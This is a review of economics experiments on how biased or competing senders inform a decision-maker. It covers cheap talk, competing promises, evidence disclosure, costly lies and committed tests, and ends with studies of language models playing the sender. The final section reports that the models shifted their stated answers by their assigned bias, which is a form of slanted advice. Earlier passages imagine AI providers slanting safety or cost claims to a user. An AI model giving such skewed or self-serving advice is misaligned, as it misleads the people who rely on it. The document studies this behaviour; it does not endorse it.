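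Their original recommendations already contained this information. X's 60 and 240 add up to 300, and Y's 120 and 220 are 100 apart. Receivers did not notice, but they might have done much better if someone had asked each sender the right question. Vespa and Wilson did not test this. The relabelled game in Taiwan comes closest to a test. Its results are encouraging, but adding up what two people say about four states is much easier than solving for a point among 129,600.

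To assign the questions this way, the receiver must know on which question, or combination of questions, each expert's interests match hers. As in Battaglini's theory, the size of the biases does not matter. X would report the true total whether his biases were −45 and +45 or −20 and +20. But with biases of −20 and +45, he would want the total to be 25 too high, and a receiver who believed him would get both answers wrong by 12.5.

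Assigning the senders to the wrong questions can leave the receiver worse off than guessing at random. Suppose that in the main game in Taiwan, the receiver asks Sender 1 about up and down and Sender 2 about left and right, and believes what they say. When the state is left and up, each sender does better by lying, whatever the other says, so Sender 1 says "down" and Sender 2 says "right". The receiver then chooses right and down and earns nothing, while a random guess would have earned her 20 points on average.

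Neither experiment tested whether people can assign each question to the right sender. Receivers in the circle experiment knew both biases exactly, and players in the Taiwan experiment could see everyone's payoffs for every state and action. In the restricted games, the experimenters chose which question each sender would answer, and they could choose correctly because they had set the payoffs. The manager who asks two AI systems about her software would have to work out which one has no reason to mislead her about safety and which has no reason to mislead her about cost. If both systems have the same reason to slant both answers, no assignment will help.

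## Experiments in which experts compete to be chosen

The senders in the earlier games wanted to move a decision up or down. An AI provider often simply wants the user to rely on its system rather than a rival's. Builders bidding for a contract and department heads seeking money for projects likewise want to be chosen. In the experiments below, each sender gains if the receiver picks him, his project or his offer, whether or not that is the best choice.

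### Why every sender claims to be good

A sender who wants an action 10 above the state still cares what the state is. He wants an action of 40 when the state is 30 and 80 when it is 70, so he doesn't want the receiver to confuse the two states. This shared interest makes vague but informative talk possible. A sender who only wants to be chosen, by contrast, wants that however good or bad he is.

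Zhang and Bayer (2022), in *Delegation based on cheap talk*, give a short proof that messages carry no information in equilibrium when senders compete to be chosen. If the receiver were more likely to pick a sender who says A than one who says B, good and bad senders would all say A. Senders will use both messages only if both give them the same chance of being picked, and the receiver has reason to treat the messages alike only if they imply the same expected quality. The proof holds whether the messages are sentences or numbers.

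It assumes that a bad sender loses nothing when the receiver picks him. *Multi-period competitive cheap talk with very biased experts* (Schmidbauer, 2016) showed that informative equilibria can exist if a sender with a poor project now may have a better one later.

### When a sender can wait for a better project

Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman (2025), in *Project selection with biased advice*, tested a simplified version of this idea at Florida State University. The receiver resembles a chief executive who can fund one project, and the senders resemble her division managers. In the basic version, each sender has a project worth $10 or $2, and only he knows which. He tells the receiver "High" or "Low". She then accepts one project or rejects them all. If she rejects them all, every sender draws a new project and they try again. When she accepts a project, she and its sender each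 earn its value, and the other senders get nothing.

Suppose there are two senders, nine projects in ten are low, and a sender with a low project expects his rival to be honest. If he says "High", the receiver always picks him when the rival says "Low" and picks him half the time when the rival says "High". He is therefore chosen with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, and the lie earns him 0.95 × $2 = $1.90 on average. If he says "Low", the game continues whenever the rival's project is also low, and he then has an even chance of eventually winning $10. Honesty therefore earns him 0.9 × 0.5 × $10 = $4.50 on average. He tells the truth out of self-interest, because a lie would use up the budget that might later fund a better project of his own.

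With n senders, a probability r that a project is low, and project values of h and l, honesty is an equilibrium when

l ≤ h × rⁿ⁻¹ ÷ (1 + r + … + rⁿ⁻¹).

More rivals make honesty harder to sustain. In the example, adding a third sender reduces the value of honesty to $2.70, while the lie still earns $1.81. If a low project pays $3.50 instead of $2, the lie earns $3.16 and the honest equilibrium disappears. Honesty is easier to sustain when good projects are rare, because a rival is then less likely to have one now.

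In one experiment, 277 people played the game once. In another, 154 people played as senders ten times each, with new partners every time. Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues report that senders with low projects told the truth 70% to 80% of the time where an honest equilibrium exists, and 40% to 50% of the time where theory predicts only babbling. Senders overstated more often than theory predicts in the first case and less often in the second.

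This summary simplifies the data. In the ten-round experiment, honesty fell by 33 percentage points, to little more than half its previous level, when the share of low projects dropped from 90% to 60%, even though an honest equilibrium exists at both shares. Senders apparently responded to how much they gained from honesty as well as to whether they gained at all.

Among people who played ten rounds, adding a third sender reduced honesty by 21 points when low projects were worth $2 and by 24 points when they were worth $3.50. Among people who played only once, honesty was 13 points lower with a third sender at $2 but 7 points higher at $3.50. The harm from extra competition is clearer among the experienced players, who also became slightly less honest over the ten rounds. This harm fits the theory in Schmidbauer (2019), *Budget selection when agents compete*, where competition makes reports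 less informative if the budget is small relative to the number of senders.

Receivers accepted more low projects that were falsely reported as "High" when there were three senders. But more honesty did not always lead to better choices. A receiver can do better with less honest senders if good projects are common enough. Suppose 900 of 1,000 projects are low and senders admit to 75% of them. The other 225 are reported as "High" along with the 100 good projects, so only 31% of "High" reports are true. If 600 projects are low and senders admit to only 40% of them, 360 false "High" reports are mixed with 400 true ones, so 53% are true.

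Just over half of receivers accepted the first "High" they heard. Another 20% to 25% rejected everything at first. A smaller group, 11% to 14%, waited to see which sender sometimes admitted to a low project, and then accepted a "High" from him. Waiting carried little risk, since the receiver could reject up to 19 sets of projects without penalty and earned nothing only if she also rejected the 20th.

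### Telling the better sender from the worse

Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal, in *What makes communication informative?*, removed future interaction from the game. Two senders had different qualities, each a multiple of 5 from 0 to 50, which both senders knew but the receiver did not. The receiver had to pick one sender. She earned an amount equal to that sender's quality, while he earned 50 and the other sender earned nothing. If the senders contradicted each other, she could not punish both, because any choice rewarded one of them.

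The 225 subjects in Istanbul played five rounds in one of three versions. Depending on the version, each sender could state his own quality as a number, write one message of up to 500 characters, or chat privately with the receiver for three and a half minutes. The figures on overstatement cover only claims that gave an exact number.

| | One number | One written message | Two-way chat |
|---|---|---|---|
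| Receiver picked the better sender | 50% | 50% | 64% |
| Worse sender overstated his own quality | 86% | 92% | 85% |
| Better sender overstated his own quality | 54% | 5% | 7% |
| The two senders' claims implied the same choice | 82% | 23% | 21% |
| Receiver followed the claims when they did | 53% | 66% | 85% |

When worse senders overstated their quality, they did so by 23 to 27 points on average. Some swapped the two numbers. For example, a sender with a quality of 25 facing a rival with 40 would claim a quality of 40 and say the rival had 25, so the receiver heard both senders claim the higher number.

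Better senders mostly told the truth when they could write freely. When they could send only a number, more than half exaggerated, perhaps because they expected the rival to exaggerate and had no way to say so. Chung and Harbaugh's unbiased experts similarly gave misleading recommendations to suspicious clients.

When the two claims differed, the higher one still came from the better sender about 60% of the time. But receivers chose the sender with the higher claim only 53% of the time, and their choices were no better than chance. They would have done better by always choosing the sender with the higher claim. Cai and Wang found the opposite with one sender, whom receivers trusted too much.

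Chat helped partly because receivers could ask questions. About 89% of senders in chats gave exact figures for both qualities, compared with 48% of those who wrote a single message. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that receivers do well when the claims are precise and do not conflict. Chats produced all four figures without a contradiction in only 12 of the 125 rounds, and receivers were right in 11 of them. In another 99 rounds, the senders contradicted each other, and receivers were right in 58, slightly more often than chance would suggest (p ≈ 0.07). Those 99 rounds account for about half of the advantage over coin tosses, so receivers may also have learned something from how the senders answered.

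A single written message was more useful in Zhang and Bayer's experiment in Adelaide. The receiver could keep her own score on an addition test or pay a bonus to replace it with one of two applicants' scores on a second test. The applicants first told her how well they had done. When they had to send a number, almost half told the truth and the rest exaggerated modestly, but receivers ignored the numbers. Receivers did respond when applicants chose a range, such as "13 to 16", or wrote freely. In the written version, one claim high enough to justify the bonus made a receiver 68 percentage points more likely to use an applicant's score, though this estimate is rough because there were only 34 receivers.

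Eleven of the Adelaide applicants wrote something irrelevant instead of making a claim, which helped receivers spot weaker applicants. These eleven had solved 9.5 sums on average, compared with 13.5 for the others, and no receiver picked any of them. In Istanbul, nearly all the worse senders were willing to lie, so their written messages gave no such clue. The Adelaide applicants also did not know their rival's score, so they could not lie by swapping the two scores.

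### Competing promises

Casella, Kartik and colleagues, in *Communication in context*, studied promises, where the receiver is uncertain about what the sender intends to do. If the receiver agrees to play, the sender gets $10 to divide between them as he likes. If she declines, everyone gets $2. Before she decides, the sender tells her how many dollars he will give her, but the offer isn't binding. In the competitive version, two senders make offers and she can play with only one of them. The other gets $2.

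In the New York University laboratory, the average nonbinding offer rose from $4.90 with one sender to $5.90 with two. In a shorter online version with smaller stakes, it rose from the equivalent of $4.75 to $5.15. The binding amount senders said they would hand over barely changed. It may have risen slightly, but none of the differences was significant in a two-sided test. Receivers did not expect significantly more money with two senders, and they were about as willing to play.

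Receivers seem to have interpreted the same offer differently when senders competed. Lone senders rarely offered $6, and more than half of those who did gave nothing. With two senders, $6 was a common offer, and fewer than 20% of those who made it gave nothing. The average payment after a $6 offer was about the same as after a $5 offer. In the laboratory, receivers who heard $6 from a competing sender most often expected $5, a pattern Casella and colleagues call "6 is the new 5".

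They explain the change by assuming that some senders hate to break their word and others do not care. With one sender, the honest ones offer $5, so a higher offer shows that the sender does not plan to pay. With a rival, an honest sender may need to offer $6 to win. Suppose everyone who offers $5 keeps his word, but only five in six of those who offer $6 do. Both offers are then worth $5 on average, so the receiver has no reason to prefer either.

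The evidence is limited. Lone senders made only 32 offers of $6 in the laboratory experiment. Online receivers also took offers more literally, and 44% of those who heard $6 from a competing sender expected the full $6. The simple model does not explain why 21% of competitive offers in the laboratory were $7, an offer that receivers found unconvincing and that usually led to low payments.

### More information or just bigger claims

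Two of the experiments varied the number of senders, and neither found that competition revealed more of the truth. In New York, adding a second sender raised promises by a dollar but barely changed receivers' expectations or the senders' payments. In Florida, adding a third sender made reports less honest. The Istanbul experiment always had two senders, so it cannot show the effect of adding a second. But receivers there could be right half the time by guessing, and with two fully informed, competing senders they did no better than that until they could question them.

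Receivers discounted inflated claims better than the single-sender experiments might suggest. In New York, they did not treat higher offers as a sign of more generous senders. In the one-shot Florida experiment, they were nearly right about how many senders would be honest. In Istanbul and Adelaide, receivers erred by giving too little weight to plain numbers. People may find it easier to suspect self-praise than a slanted report about something else. But receivers were better at judging the general level of inflation than at spotting which sender was lying.

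### What receivers learned about their choices

Most of these receivers had little or no chance to learn from mistakes, because the New York and Istanbul experiments gave no feedback between rounds and receivers in Adelaide made only one decision. They are therefore a fair comparison for users who never find out whether an AI system's advice was right. But the receivers could draw on a lifetime of dealing with people who make promises and praise themselves, and users may not have equally reliable instincts about AI systems. Collina and colleagues' guarantee for a user who picks the single best AI requires much more knowledge, since she must know how well each system serves her on average.

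Partial feedback can expose only some lies. In *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2019), a laboratory experiment in Lyon, a project manager saw three cards, each equally likely to show a star or be blank, and told an investor how many stars he had. He earned 230 tokens if she invested with him and 30 if she did not. The computer then revealed one of his cards, and a star meant that the investment succeeded. A blank card would expose a manager who had claimed three stars, but neither result could expose a false claim of two, because a hand with two stars also contains a blank.

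| | One manager | Two competing managers |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, new partners each round | 50% | 60% |
| False claims, same partners throughout | 31% | 33% |

Competition did not reduce lying, whether partners changed every round or stayed the same. When partners changed, it encouraged riskier lies, and managers who had seen two stars claimed three in 49% of cases, up from 35% without a rival. Keeping the same partners together was much better at reducing lying, because investors who caught a manager lying could stop investing or, if he had a rival, switch to the rival, and they did.

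This threat had little effect on lies that investors could not catch. Managers with one star claimed two in 45% to 49% of cases in all four versions. In a later version of the paper, which omits the competitive treatments, Tergiman and Villeval (2021) found that investors did not punish managers who kept to such lies, and that these managers earned more as a result. An AI provider that calls a software release "probably safe" would be similarly hard to catch, since neither a crash nor a smooth launch would prove the claim false.

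## Experiments with checkable evidence, costly lies and committed reports

The investors in Lyon could sometimes catch a liar because the computer revealed one card. Other experiments restrict senders more tightly. In some, senders can hide evidence but not fake it. In others, they pay more for bigger lies, or must choose how to inform the receiver before they know the facts. A second sender helped receivers when senders could not fake evidence and when they committed in advance, but hardly helped when lies only cost them money.

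### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists call the choice between showing evidence and withholding it "disclosure". Suppose a sender holds a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can show it or stay silent. The receiver guesses the number and earns more the closer she gets. The sender earns more the higher the guess.

If she learned nothing from silence, she would guess 3, the average. A sender with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by showing it. Once she realises this, she infers from silence that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she guesses 2, and a sender with a 3 has reason to show it. Silence now means 1 or 2, so she guesses 1.5, and a sender with a 2 shows his number as well. Only senders with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing it. Economists call this process unravelling, and it lets the receiver learn the whole truth from a single biased sender.

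It works only if she is suspicious enough of silence. If she guesses 2.3 when she sees nothing, a sender with a 2 does better by keeping quiet. She must also know that the sender has evidence and can show it for free, because otherwise silence may have an innocent explanation.

### Opposed senders as a substitute for suspicion

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between senders can reveal the truth even to a receiver who isn't suspicious of silence. Suppose two senders know a number from 0 to 100 and can both prove it. One wants the receiver to make a higher guess and the other wants a lower one. If neither shows her the number, she guesses 50. If the number is 70, the first sender shows it, because he prefers a guess of 70 to one of 50. If it is 30, the second sender shows it, because he prefers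 30 to 50. Any wrong guess would be worse for one of the senders than the right one, so that sender has a reason to show her the number.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) states the general result that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants the receiver to know it.

The result weakens when a sender may have no proof. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study two opposed senders, each of whom has either the same piece of evidence or none. Each discloses less than he would if he were the only sender, because silence hurts him less. When neither shows anything, the receiver cannot tell whether the high-leaning sender is hiding bad news or the low-leaning sender is hiding good news.

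### How real receivers read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin ran a laboratory version of the game with numbers from 1 to 5 and a single sender. Unravelling was incomplete, partly because receivers were too optimistic about the numbers senders hid. Sheth (*Disclosure of information under competition*, 2019) adapted their design to test whether a rival sender would change this.

Sheth recruited 173 people in Nottingham, most of them undergraduates, who played 30 rounds without feedback. In the competitive version, two senders each drew a number and decided separately whether to show it. The receiver guessed both numbers and named the sender she preferred. The computer then selected that sender with 75% probability and otherwise selected the other. Only the selected sender earned anything, and the receiver's pay depended on how well she had guessed that sender's number.

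| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who showed a 1 | 7% | 9% |
| Senders who showed a 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Senders who showed a 3 | 71% | 85% |
| Senders who showed a 4 | 91% | 98% |
| Senders who showed a 5 | 97% | 98% |
| Average hidden number | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Receivers' average guess at a hidden number | 2.29 | 2.23 |

A rival made senders significantly more likely to show a 2, a 3 or a 4. Averaged over the five numbers, disclosure rose from 58% to 66%. Complete unravelling would require at least 80%, because only senders with a 1 may stay silent. Most senders with a 2 still hid it, and a lone sender did better on average by hiding it, since receivers who saw nothing guessed 2.29 on average.

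Receivers guessed about the same number after a blank message whether or not the other sender had shown his, although Sheth had expected a blank message to look worse next to a shown number. Because senders hid lower numbers when they had a rival and receivers' guesses hardly changed, receivers overestimated hidden numbers by 0.62 with two senders, up from 0.44 with one.

Sheth also asked receivers how often they thought senders showed each number. Receivers underestimated how often senders showed middling and high numbers, so they overestimated the chance that a blank message concealed a good number. With one sender, though, these beliefs implied a guess of about 1.99, so most of the error came from receivers not making the guess their own beliefs implied. With two senders, the beliefs implied a guess of 2.09, and mistaken beliefs accounted for most of the error.

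Receivers nevertheless earned more with two senders (p = 0.010). Part of this gain arose because receivers could favour a sender who had shown his number. When Sheth removed that advantage by averaging each receiver's earnings over both senders, the gain was only marginally significant (p = 0.054).

The design probably encouraged disclosure, because receivers earned money for accuracy, whatever the number was, and so had good reason to prefer any sender who showed his. When one sender showed a 2 and the other showed nothing, receivers preferred the one who showed the 2 in 74 of 78 cases. Receivers' average guess at a hidden number was above 2, so a shopper looking for the better product might instead choose the sender who showed nothing.

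The experiment does not test Milgrom and Roberts's argument either, because the two senders held separate numbers and competed to be chosen, and neither could expose the other's low number. Sheth describes an auction experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which competing sellers chose which evidence to show. They showed more than a single seller did, but buyers failed to allow for how sellers had selected the evidence and were no better off.

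### When it costs money to show evidence

Showing evidence can be costly for companies, which may have to pay lawyers to prepare documents or give away secrets to competitors when they publish data. Kartik and colleagues analysed how the costs of showing or hiding evidence affect the value of a second sender whose evidence is independent of the first one's. If neither costs anything, each sender discloses exactly what he would on his own, and the receiver gains from hearing both. If hiding evidence is costly, for example because a regulator fines companies for it, a second sender makes the first disclose more. If showing evidence is costly, a second sender makes the first disclose less, and the receiver can end up worse off even when the two senders' interests are opposed.

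In their example, the answer to a question is yes or no with equal probability. Each sender has evidence 80% of the time. The evidence is conclusive in 30% of those cases, and in the rest it points to the right answer 70% of the time. One sender wants the receiver to put a high probability on yes, and the other wants a low one. Showing evidence lowers a sender's payoff by 0.36, on a scale where moving the receiver from certain no to certain yes is worth 1.

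Suppose the first sender has weak evidence for yes, which would raise the receiver's belief in yes to 0.70. Showing it costs him 0.36, which leaves him with 0.70 − 0.36 = 0.34. If he is the only sender, he shows it, because her belief would fall to 0.31 if he stayed silent. Now add an opposed sender who discloses as he would if he were the only sender. The first sender thinks yes is probably right, so he expects the other's evidence, or lack of it, to move her towards yes. If he stays silent, he expects her belief to average 0.38, which is better for him than 0.34, so he doesn't show his evidence.

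The opposed sender has the same reason to keep quiet, and in equilibrium both show only conclusive evidence. The receiver learns the answer 24% of the time and otherwise learns nothing. Her average squared error is 0.76 × 0.25 = 0.19, compared with 0.186 when she hears from one sender. The example proves that an opposed sender can do harm, but the difference is tiny and gives no reason to expect much harm.

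### Lies that cost more the larger they are

Many real claims can be faked, but faking them takes effort. A manager who inflates profits must falsify records, and a bigger lie usually takes more work and carries more risk. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) built this into an experiment with 192 students at the University of Trento, reported in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*.

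In each round, the computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to zero. The right answer was Black if the number was positive and Red if it was negative. The receiver earned 600 points for choosing the right colour and 200 for the wrong one. One sender earned 1,200 points if the receiver chose Black and 400 if the receiver chose Red, and the other sender's payoffs were the reverse. Both senders knew the number and could report any number in the range, but they lost 8.33 points for each unit between their report and the true number. In the comparison treatment, only the sender who earned more from Black could report, while the other watched.

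A sender gains 800 points by changing the receiver's choice, so he should never lie by more than 96 units. In theory, a receiver with one sender can use this limit by choosing Black only when he reports 96 or more. If the true number is −1, he would have to spend 808 points to report 96, so he does not try. If it is 10, he spends 717 points and she chooses Black. The receiver always chooses correctly, but a sender with good news may have to exaggerate greatly to persuade her.

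Full revelation is also possible with two senders, but the one-sender and two-sender games both have much less informative equilibria. In the worst single-sender equilibrium, the receiver is right only 53% of the time. For two senders, Albertazzi and colleagues calculated an equilibrium in which the receiver follows the average of the two reports and is right 62% of the time.

| | One sender | Two opposed senders |
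|---|---|---|
| Receiver chose the right colour | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Right when the answer was Black | 81% | 75% |
| Right when the answer was Red | 64% | 73% |
| Truthful reports | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Points spent on lies, per group | 86 | 182 |
| Total earnings, per group | 2,003 | 1,914 |

The second sender raised the share of right choices by less than two percentage points and had no significant effect on the receiver's earnings. Receivers were right 95% of the time when both reports pointed to the same colour, but only 49% of the time, no better than chance, when the reports pointed to different colours. These figures imply that the senders agreed on the colour in only a little over half the rounds.

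Receivers gained about 7 points a round from competition, but the two senders together lost about 96, and the fall in overall earnings was statistically significant. Before paying for their lies, the senders always earned 1,600 points between them, so persuading the receiver only moved points from one to the other. Each spent about as much on lies as a lone sender did, which doubled the total. Albertazzi and colleagues connect this fall in earnings to the economist Gordon Tullock's complaint that both sides in adversarial trials waste resources trying to sway the decision. That reading treats everything spent on lying as waste, but if the cost were a fine, somebody else would receive the money.

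### Why the opponent helped so little

*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) had already given a theoretical reason to doubt that two opposed senders would reveal everything when lies are costly. In its model, at least one sender misreports in every equilibrium. The receiver still always chooses correctly in some equilibria, but these depend on beliefs that jump when a report changes slightly. They don't survive a small chance of error, the same kind of test Battaglini used against full revelation in cheap talk.

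In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, both senders tell the truth when the state is extreme, because the penalty for a lie big enough to change the decision would outweigh the gain. When the state is closer to the receiver's point of indifference, each sender sometimes lies. If the senders are evenly matched, the receiver follows the more extreme report, which is the same as following the sign of the two reports' average.

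The students behaved roughly like this. Most lies came when the number was near zero, and receivers usually chose the colour that the average report indicated. But when the truth favoured the other side, senders reported the wrong colour only 41% to 46% of the time, whereas the equilibrium with averaging predicts 60%. Receivers with two senders therefore learned less than in the best equilibrium but more than in the one that Vaccari's theory makes more plausible.

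Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, explain that a lone sender who prefers Black causes mistakes when the answer is Red. An opposed sender prevents some of these mistakes but causes new ones when the answer is Black. In the Trento results, adding the second sender lowered receivers' error rate from 36% to 27% when the answer was Red and raised it from 19% to 25% when it was Black.

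For evenly matched senders, Sanesi and Vaccari predict that the benefit outweighs the harm. Their rule for choosing among equilibria selects the least informative one with one sender and the one with averaging with two. In the Trento game, that would raise the share of correct receivers from 53% to 62%. The actual rise was much smaller, mainly because receivers with one sender were already right 72% of the time. Lone senders reported the wrong colour in only 39% of the cases where it could have helped them, compared with 95% in the least informative equilibrium. Strong results with one sender also left little room for improvement in the Hong Kong experiment on cheap talk.

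Their theory also suggests choosing a second sender whose cost of lying is high enough that he does not distort his own reports. The receiver gains because this sender can still contradict the first. Albertazzi and colleagues gave both senders the same costs, so their experiment does not test this. Even when the receiver is better informed, the players' combined payoff may not be higher. Sanesi and Vaccari show that a lone sender's lies can raise it if his gain from the wrong decision exceeds the others' losses and the cost of the lies.

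### Senders who commit to a test

Senders can also commit in advance, as AI developers do in Collina and colleagues' theory when they release a model. For example, a company might commission a clinical trial and agree to publish the result whatever it is.

Gentzkow and Kamenica asked when competition between such senders can leave the receiver with less information than collusion would. Suppose that, whatever tests the others have chosen, each sender can add one that produces any result that is more informative and that the group could have produced together. Competition then never reveals strictly less than collusion, whatever the senders want. If all senders also have access to the same tests, adding another sender cannot make the least informative equilibria less informative.

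Without that condition, competition can lead experts to reveal less. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two companies whose drugs each have a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. If neither company publishes its tests, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one publishes, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%. If both publish, each gets 34%. Both would gain from an agreement to publish, but each does better by hiding its results whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If each company could also test the other's drug, full revelation would be an equilibrium.

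Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, tested a related prediction about two senders who have exactly opposite interests and move one after the other. A computer drew a ball at random from a box of three red and seven blue balls, and the receiver had to guess its colour. The first sender earned money if the receiver guessed red, and the second if the receiver guessed blue. Nobody knew the colour, but each sender could choose a detector that reported on it automatically. A full detector was always right, and an empty one reported nothing. The first sender's partial detector always identified a red ball correctly but reported a blue one as red 20% of the time. The second sender's partial detector made the opposite mistake.

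With only the first sender, theory predicts he will use the partial detector. It reports red with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and 68% of those reports are true, so the receiver should believe them. The sender then wins 44% of the time, compared with 30% if he uses the full detector.

An opponent removes this advantage. If the first detector reports red, the second sender can use his own partial detector, which reports blue for every blue ball and for 20% of red ones. After two conflicting reports, the chance of a red ball is back to 30%, so the receiver should guess blue. The first sender now wins only when the ball is red and the second detector also reports red, which happens 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the time. He does better with the full detector, so the receiver learns the ball's color. Wu and Ye calculate that the senders would also fully reveal the color if they chose at the same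 time, as in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model.

In the experiment, 197 students at the University of Arizona played 30 rounds with feedback. Wu and Ye calculated that a receiver who reasoned perfectly from the reports would have guessed right 87.9% of the time with one sender and 95.6% with two. Real receivers guessed right 86% of the time with one sender and 93% with two, so their share of wrong guesses fell by half. Their earnings are not directly comparable, because a right guess paid 50 points with one sender and 70 with two.

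Most of the improvement came from having a second detector. The first sender became somewhat less evasive, using the partial detector 48% of the time instead of 66%, but his use of the full detector did not rise significantly. Wu and Ye attribute only 27% of the increase in information to his change of behaviour. That share rises to 50% if they exclude players who often chose the empty detector, which is a poor choice for the first sender and may indicate confusion.

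Full revelation failed because later players did not reliably punish evasion. After the first sender's partial detector reported red, the second sender chose the empty detector 14% of the time, giving up his chance to challenge the report. When two partial detectors disagreed, receivers guessed blue, the better choice, only 77% of the time. As a result, the first sender earned about as much from the partial detector as from the full one.

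### Comparing the three settings

| Experiment | What the receiver could rely on | Result with one sender | Result with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden numbers (Sheth) | Any number a sender showed was true | Senders showed 58% of numbers | Senders showed 66% |
| Costly lies (Albertazzi and colleagues) | She knew what each lie would cost | Right 72% of the time | Right 74% of the time |
| Chosen detectors (Wu and Ye) | She knew each detector's error rates and saw its report | Right 86% of the time | Right 93% of the time |

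The three experiments measured different things, but they can be roughly compared by how much a second sender reduced the problem that remained with one. In Arizona, adding a second sender eliminated about half of the receiver's wrong guesses. In Nottingham, the share of numbers that senders hid fell by about a fifth. In Trento, wrong choices fell by about 6%, which could easily be chance, while spending on lies doubled.

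In the Nottingham and Arizona experiments, receivers could use a second message without deciding whom to believe, because any number shown on the screen in Nottingham was true and the detector's error rates in Arizona were public. In the Trento experiment, a receiver who saw two conflicting reports knew that somebody had lied but had little idea who.

The experiments also differed in whether the second sender could add new information. In Nottingham he had his own number, and in Arizona he could run another test. In Trento both senders knew the same number, so the second could help only by contradicting the first or deterring him from lying. Checkable messages may therefore explain only part of the difference in results.

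## Language models placed in the same games

Some recent experiments made a language model the sender and measured what it revealed, and others gave models biased or conflicting advice and measured how they used it. As senders, models revealed far more than equilibrium allows, at least when the prompt stated their bias. As receivers, they often followed advice that they could recognise as bad when asked.

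### Senders with a stated bias

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The prompt gave the model the state (a number between 0 and 1), the payoff rule and the bias, which ranged from 0 to 0.12. The model had to write one short message to the receiver. One version of the prompt was neutral, another included an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, and a third stressed honesty. The researchers made 39,569 calls to the models in all, including some later additions.

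A statistical program took the place of a second player. It compared each model's messages with the true states and estimated the state behind each message, like a receiver who has seen many earlier messages and learned which states they went with.

The table shows how much the messages revealed about the state in the three main versions of the prompt. A score of 0 means they revealed nothing, and 1 means they always showed which twentieth of the scale the state was in.

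| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every state revealed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required message format in 16% of its calls. Like people, the other models revealed less as the bias grew, but they still revealed far more than the equilibrium level. Whether the prompt stressed payoffs or honesty made almost no difference.

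Models mostly announced the state plus their bias. With a state of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, the typical message was "0.52". A receiver who knows the bias can subtract 0.12 and recover the state exactly. The statistical program did much the same, but learned the size of the shift from past messages and states. If every message had followed this pattern, the scores would have stayed close to 1, so some messages must have departed from it at the larger biases.

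Calling this behaviour "truthful" is generous, because "0.52" is false and is the best lie to tell a receiver who believes everything. But with biases this small, even such a receiver would do fairly well. Her average loss would be at most 0.12², or about 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the two-interval equilibrium.

### Can models send the vaguer message?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether models could send the vaguer messages that equilibrium requires. In the "hint" condition, the prompt gave the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium, and the model had to work out their boundaries. With a bias of 0.12, the right answer is two intervals that meet at 0.26.

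The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, could often do this. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%. The other four models almost never succeeded.

A model could pass this test by recalling a standard formula from its training data. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the prompt named two intervals too many, a number no equilibrium can have. Despite the false hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, so it was probably doing some of the calculation itself. GPT-5.5 almost never did, and instead sent labels such as "Interval 9", so its success with the correct hint may reflect either calculation or recall.

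None of the reasoning models used the equilibrium messages without a hint. They had no reason to, because being vague did not benefit them in this experiment. The statistical program adjusted to each model's habits, so exaggeration could not mislead it for long. Against such a receiver, a sender with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.014 on average if it reveals everything and 0.050 if it uses the two intervals. The hint increased the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The results therefore do not show what models would do if they could gain by being vague.

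### How the program misread the messages

The first version of the statistical program badly misrepresented the results in the hint condition. It took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states, which worked when all the messages were plain numbers. With the hint, however, one model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another. The program read these as 7 and 0.51 and put both on the same scale.

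With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the correct interval out of seven in 80% of its messages, but the program counted only two intervals in use and gave the model an information score of 0.17. Hasani Balyani and colleagues then changed the program to treat each type of message separately, and the score rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. They also added a check that searches the text for a correct interval without using a statistical model.

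The main finding about plain numbers does not depend on this correction. But the mistake matters for anyone who uses software to measure how much an AI adviser reveals, because a program written for a different format can rate a precise message as almost uninformative.

### Bias that comes from training

The manager with the software faces a different problem, because nobody has told her how her AI system is biased, and any bias probably comes from its training, not from a payoff rule in a prompt.

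The results give some reason for optimism, because models from several developers exaggerated in the same simple way, even when prompted to maximise their own payoff. If a trained-in bias also shifts answers by a steady amount, a user could estimate the shift from past cases where she later learned the truth, without knowing where the bias came from.

But she does need those past cases, because she cannot subtract a bias of unknown size. Also, when a prompt gives the bias as a number, a model can simply add that number to its answer, but a bias from training may not shift answers by a fixed amount.

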